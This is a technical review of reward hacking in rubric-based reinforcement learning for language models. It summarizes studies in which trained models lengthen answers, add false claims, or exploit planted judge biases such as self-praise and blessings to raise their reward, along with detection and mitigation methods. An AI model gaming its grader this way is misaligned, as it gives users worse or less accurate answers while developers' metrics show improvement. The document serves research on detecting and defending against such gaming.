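A better grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

Without the rubric, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall score fell by 1.02. The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

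The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

Longer answers contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more content criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of them (−0.01). A patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics to test the cause.

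The 78.4% also depends on the judges' criteria. Their prompt listed conciseness as a quality and told them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They were therefore applying their own general rubric, which penalizes long answers. No doctors compared the two models. The drop in factual correctness is still hard to dismiss, because all three judges found it.

The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the judges' overall score fell by 0.24. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults, but the answers there had also grown less, so the smaller drop may not be due to better rubrics.

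Scores still fell less with the strong grader. In medicine, the overall score from one judge fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and had it write ten answers per question. They then computed

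Δ = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it,

using the same answers both times and averaging over tokens. Suppose a typical token has a probability of 0.60 when the model sees the rubric and 0.45 when it doesn't. Then Δ = ln(0.45 / 0.60) ≈ −0.29. As Δ approaches zero, the model becomes more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

The measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. With the weak graders, it peaked in the middle of training and then leveled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

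Δ can't detect omissions because it uses the model's rubric-guided answers as the target. With the strong medical grader, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

### CHERRL plants a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a grader's biases the model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL that adds a known bias to an LLM judge's score:

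training reward = judge's score + 0.5 × bias.

The bias term is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The environment records the bias term and the judge's original score separately, so researchers can see when the bias term rises but the original score does not.

When trained with each bias on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset, Qwen3-4B exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, it began exploiting the blessings bias at step 68, the words bias at step 91 and the self-praise bias at step 460, but it never exploited the format bias.

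Biases tended to emerge earlier when the feature already appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones. The odds of self-praise were initially about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, so learning the task discouraged it at first. This pattern is only suggestive because there were just six successful cases.

Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Starting late did not make the problem less harmful, but a developer who watched only the first 400 steps would have missed it.

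Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for when hacking began by comparing early and late answers. Its best version found the start in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that checked one step at a time missed three of the six. The agent doesn't fix the reward, and each test covered only one planted bias.

### Rubric Dropout hides part of the rubric

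If every training step rewards the same criteria, a shortcut that satisfies one of them is rewarded every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of the criteria at each step. It removes the same ones for all answers to a prompt, because otherwise two identical answers could get different rewards. The method requires no extra grading.

On average, dropout only scales down the score differences between answers, and GRPO's normalization largely removes that effect. The remaining effect is noise, which is greatest when an answer's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts more than broad improvement, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

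They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and evaluated them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The table compares ordinary training with 50% dropout. All scores are percentages from Sonnet, and "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and test | Peak, ordinary | Peak, dropout | Late, ordinary | Late, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
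| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In every row, ordinary training at its peak scores higher than dropout does late in training, so stopping at the right time would help more than dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

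The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest in the table, from the 4B run, disappeared when the researchers repeated that run with dropout. The second run scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, about the same as ordinary training. The seven-point gain in science is larger than this variation, but it comes from a single pair of runs.

In medicine, dropout rates from 20% to 50% gave higher scores late in training than ordinary training did, while a rate of 60% gave a slightly lower score, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Another method, which gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, scored 1.2 points below ordinary training.

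Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups similar criteria and removes them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, in an earlier pair of runs with the 4B model in medicine, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

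### RubricArmor attacks the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a bad answer that should still satisfy the rubric. A grader checks that it gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

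In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent. For the bicarbonate question, an attack might produce an answer that includes the invented drug allergy.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual bad answers. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain did not come from making the rubrics longer.

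The researchers then trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 general chat prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% before training to 32.4% with the best competing rubrics and 33.6% with RubricArmor.

The evidence that this reduces reward hacking is indirect. The models still did well after corrections for length and style, but the study did not track undeserved credit during training. It also did not train models on medical or scientific questions, where a model may be less able to recognize a dangerous answer. If the judge misses a defect, the rubric still won't cover it.

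### Changing a rubric without retraining

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) uses the rubric while the model is answering, so users can edit the criteria or weights without the retraining that an edited reward requires. A manager model asks the user about their priorities and writes weighted criteria, which go into a worker model's prompt. The worker can make several attempts, and the manager picks the one with the highest rubric score.

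The manager applies edited weights immediately when it chooses between finished attempts. Suppose one report scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first report wins 0.80 to 0.74. With equal weights, the second wins 0.80 to 0.65. Whether the worker also writes differently depends on how well it follows the rubric in its prompt.

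Masters and colleagues tested the system on 44 office tasks, such as preparing spreadsheets and documents. Expert rubrics determined the final score, from 0 to 1.

| Rubric given to the worker | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| From a manager trained by imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| From a manager with further reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| The expert rubric itself | 0.70 | 0.81 |

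With one attempt, the best learned rubric raised the score by only 0.04, so most of its benefit came from choosing among attempts. Even with the expert rubric in its prompt, the worker averaged 0.70, so it followed the criteria only in part. Without a rubric, the manager picked by its own judgment, and having eight attempts to choose from did not improve the score. The study did not compare rubrics with a learned reward model for choosing answers.

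The further training raised the agreement between the manager's ranking of attempts and the experts' ranking from 0.81 to 0.87 out of 1. Even a poor ordering gets some credit on this measure, and the system never matched the experts' top three exactly. The learned rubrics had about 12 criteria each, roughly as many as the expert rubrics, which is short enough for a user to read one before starting a task.

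Results from Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest that including a rubric in the prompt can raise scores considerably. The panel gave their untrained model 0.75 when the prompt included the medical rubric. Without the rubric, the model scored 0.25 before training and at most 0.38 after training with the weak grader. This comparison overstates the benefit of prompting, because many criteria contain facts that the answer needs. For example, a doctor could write "recommends about 150 mEq" into the prompt only if they already knew the dose.

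This approach is better suited to a user's preferences, since the user can supply information the model lacks. But the main experiments in *ARCANE* compare rubrics from different sources. They don't measure how much the worker's answers shift when a single weight, such as the weight for brevity, changes.
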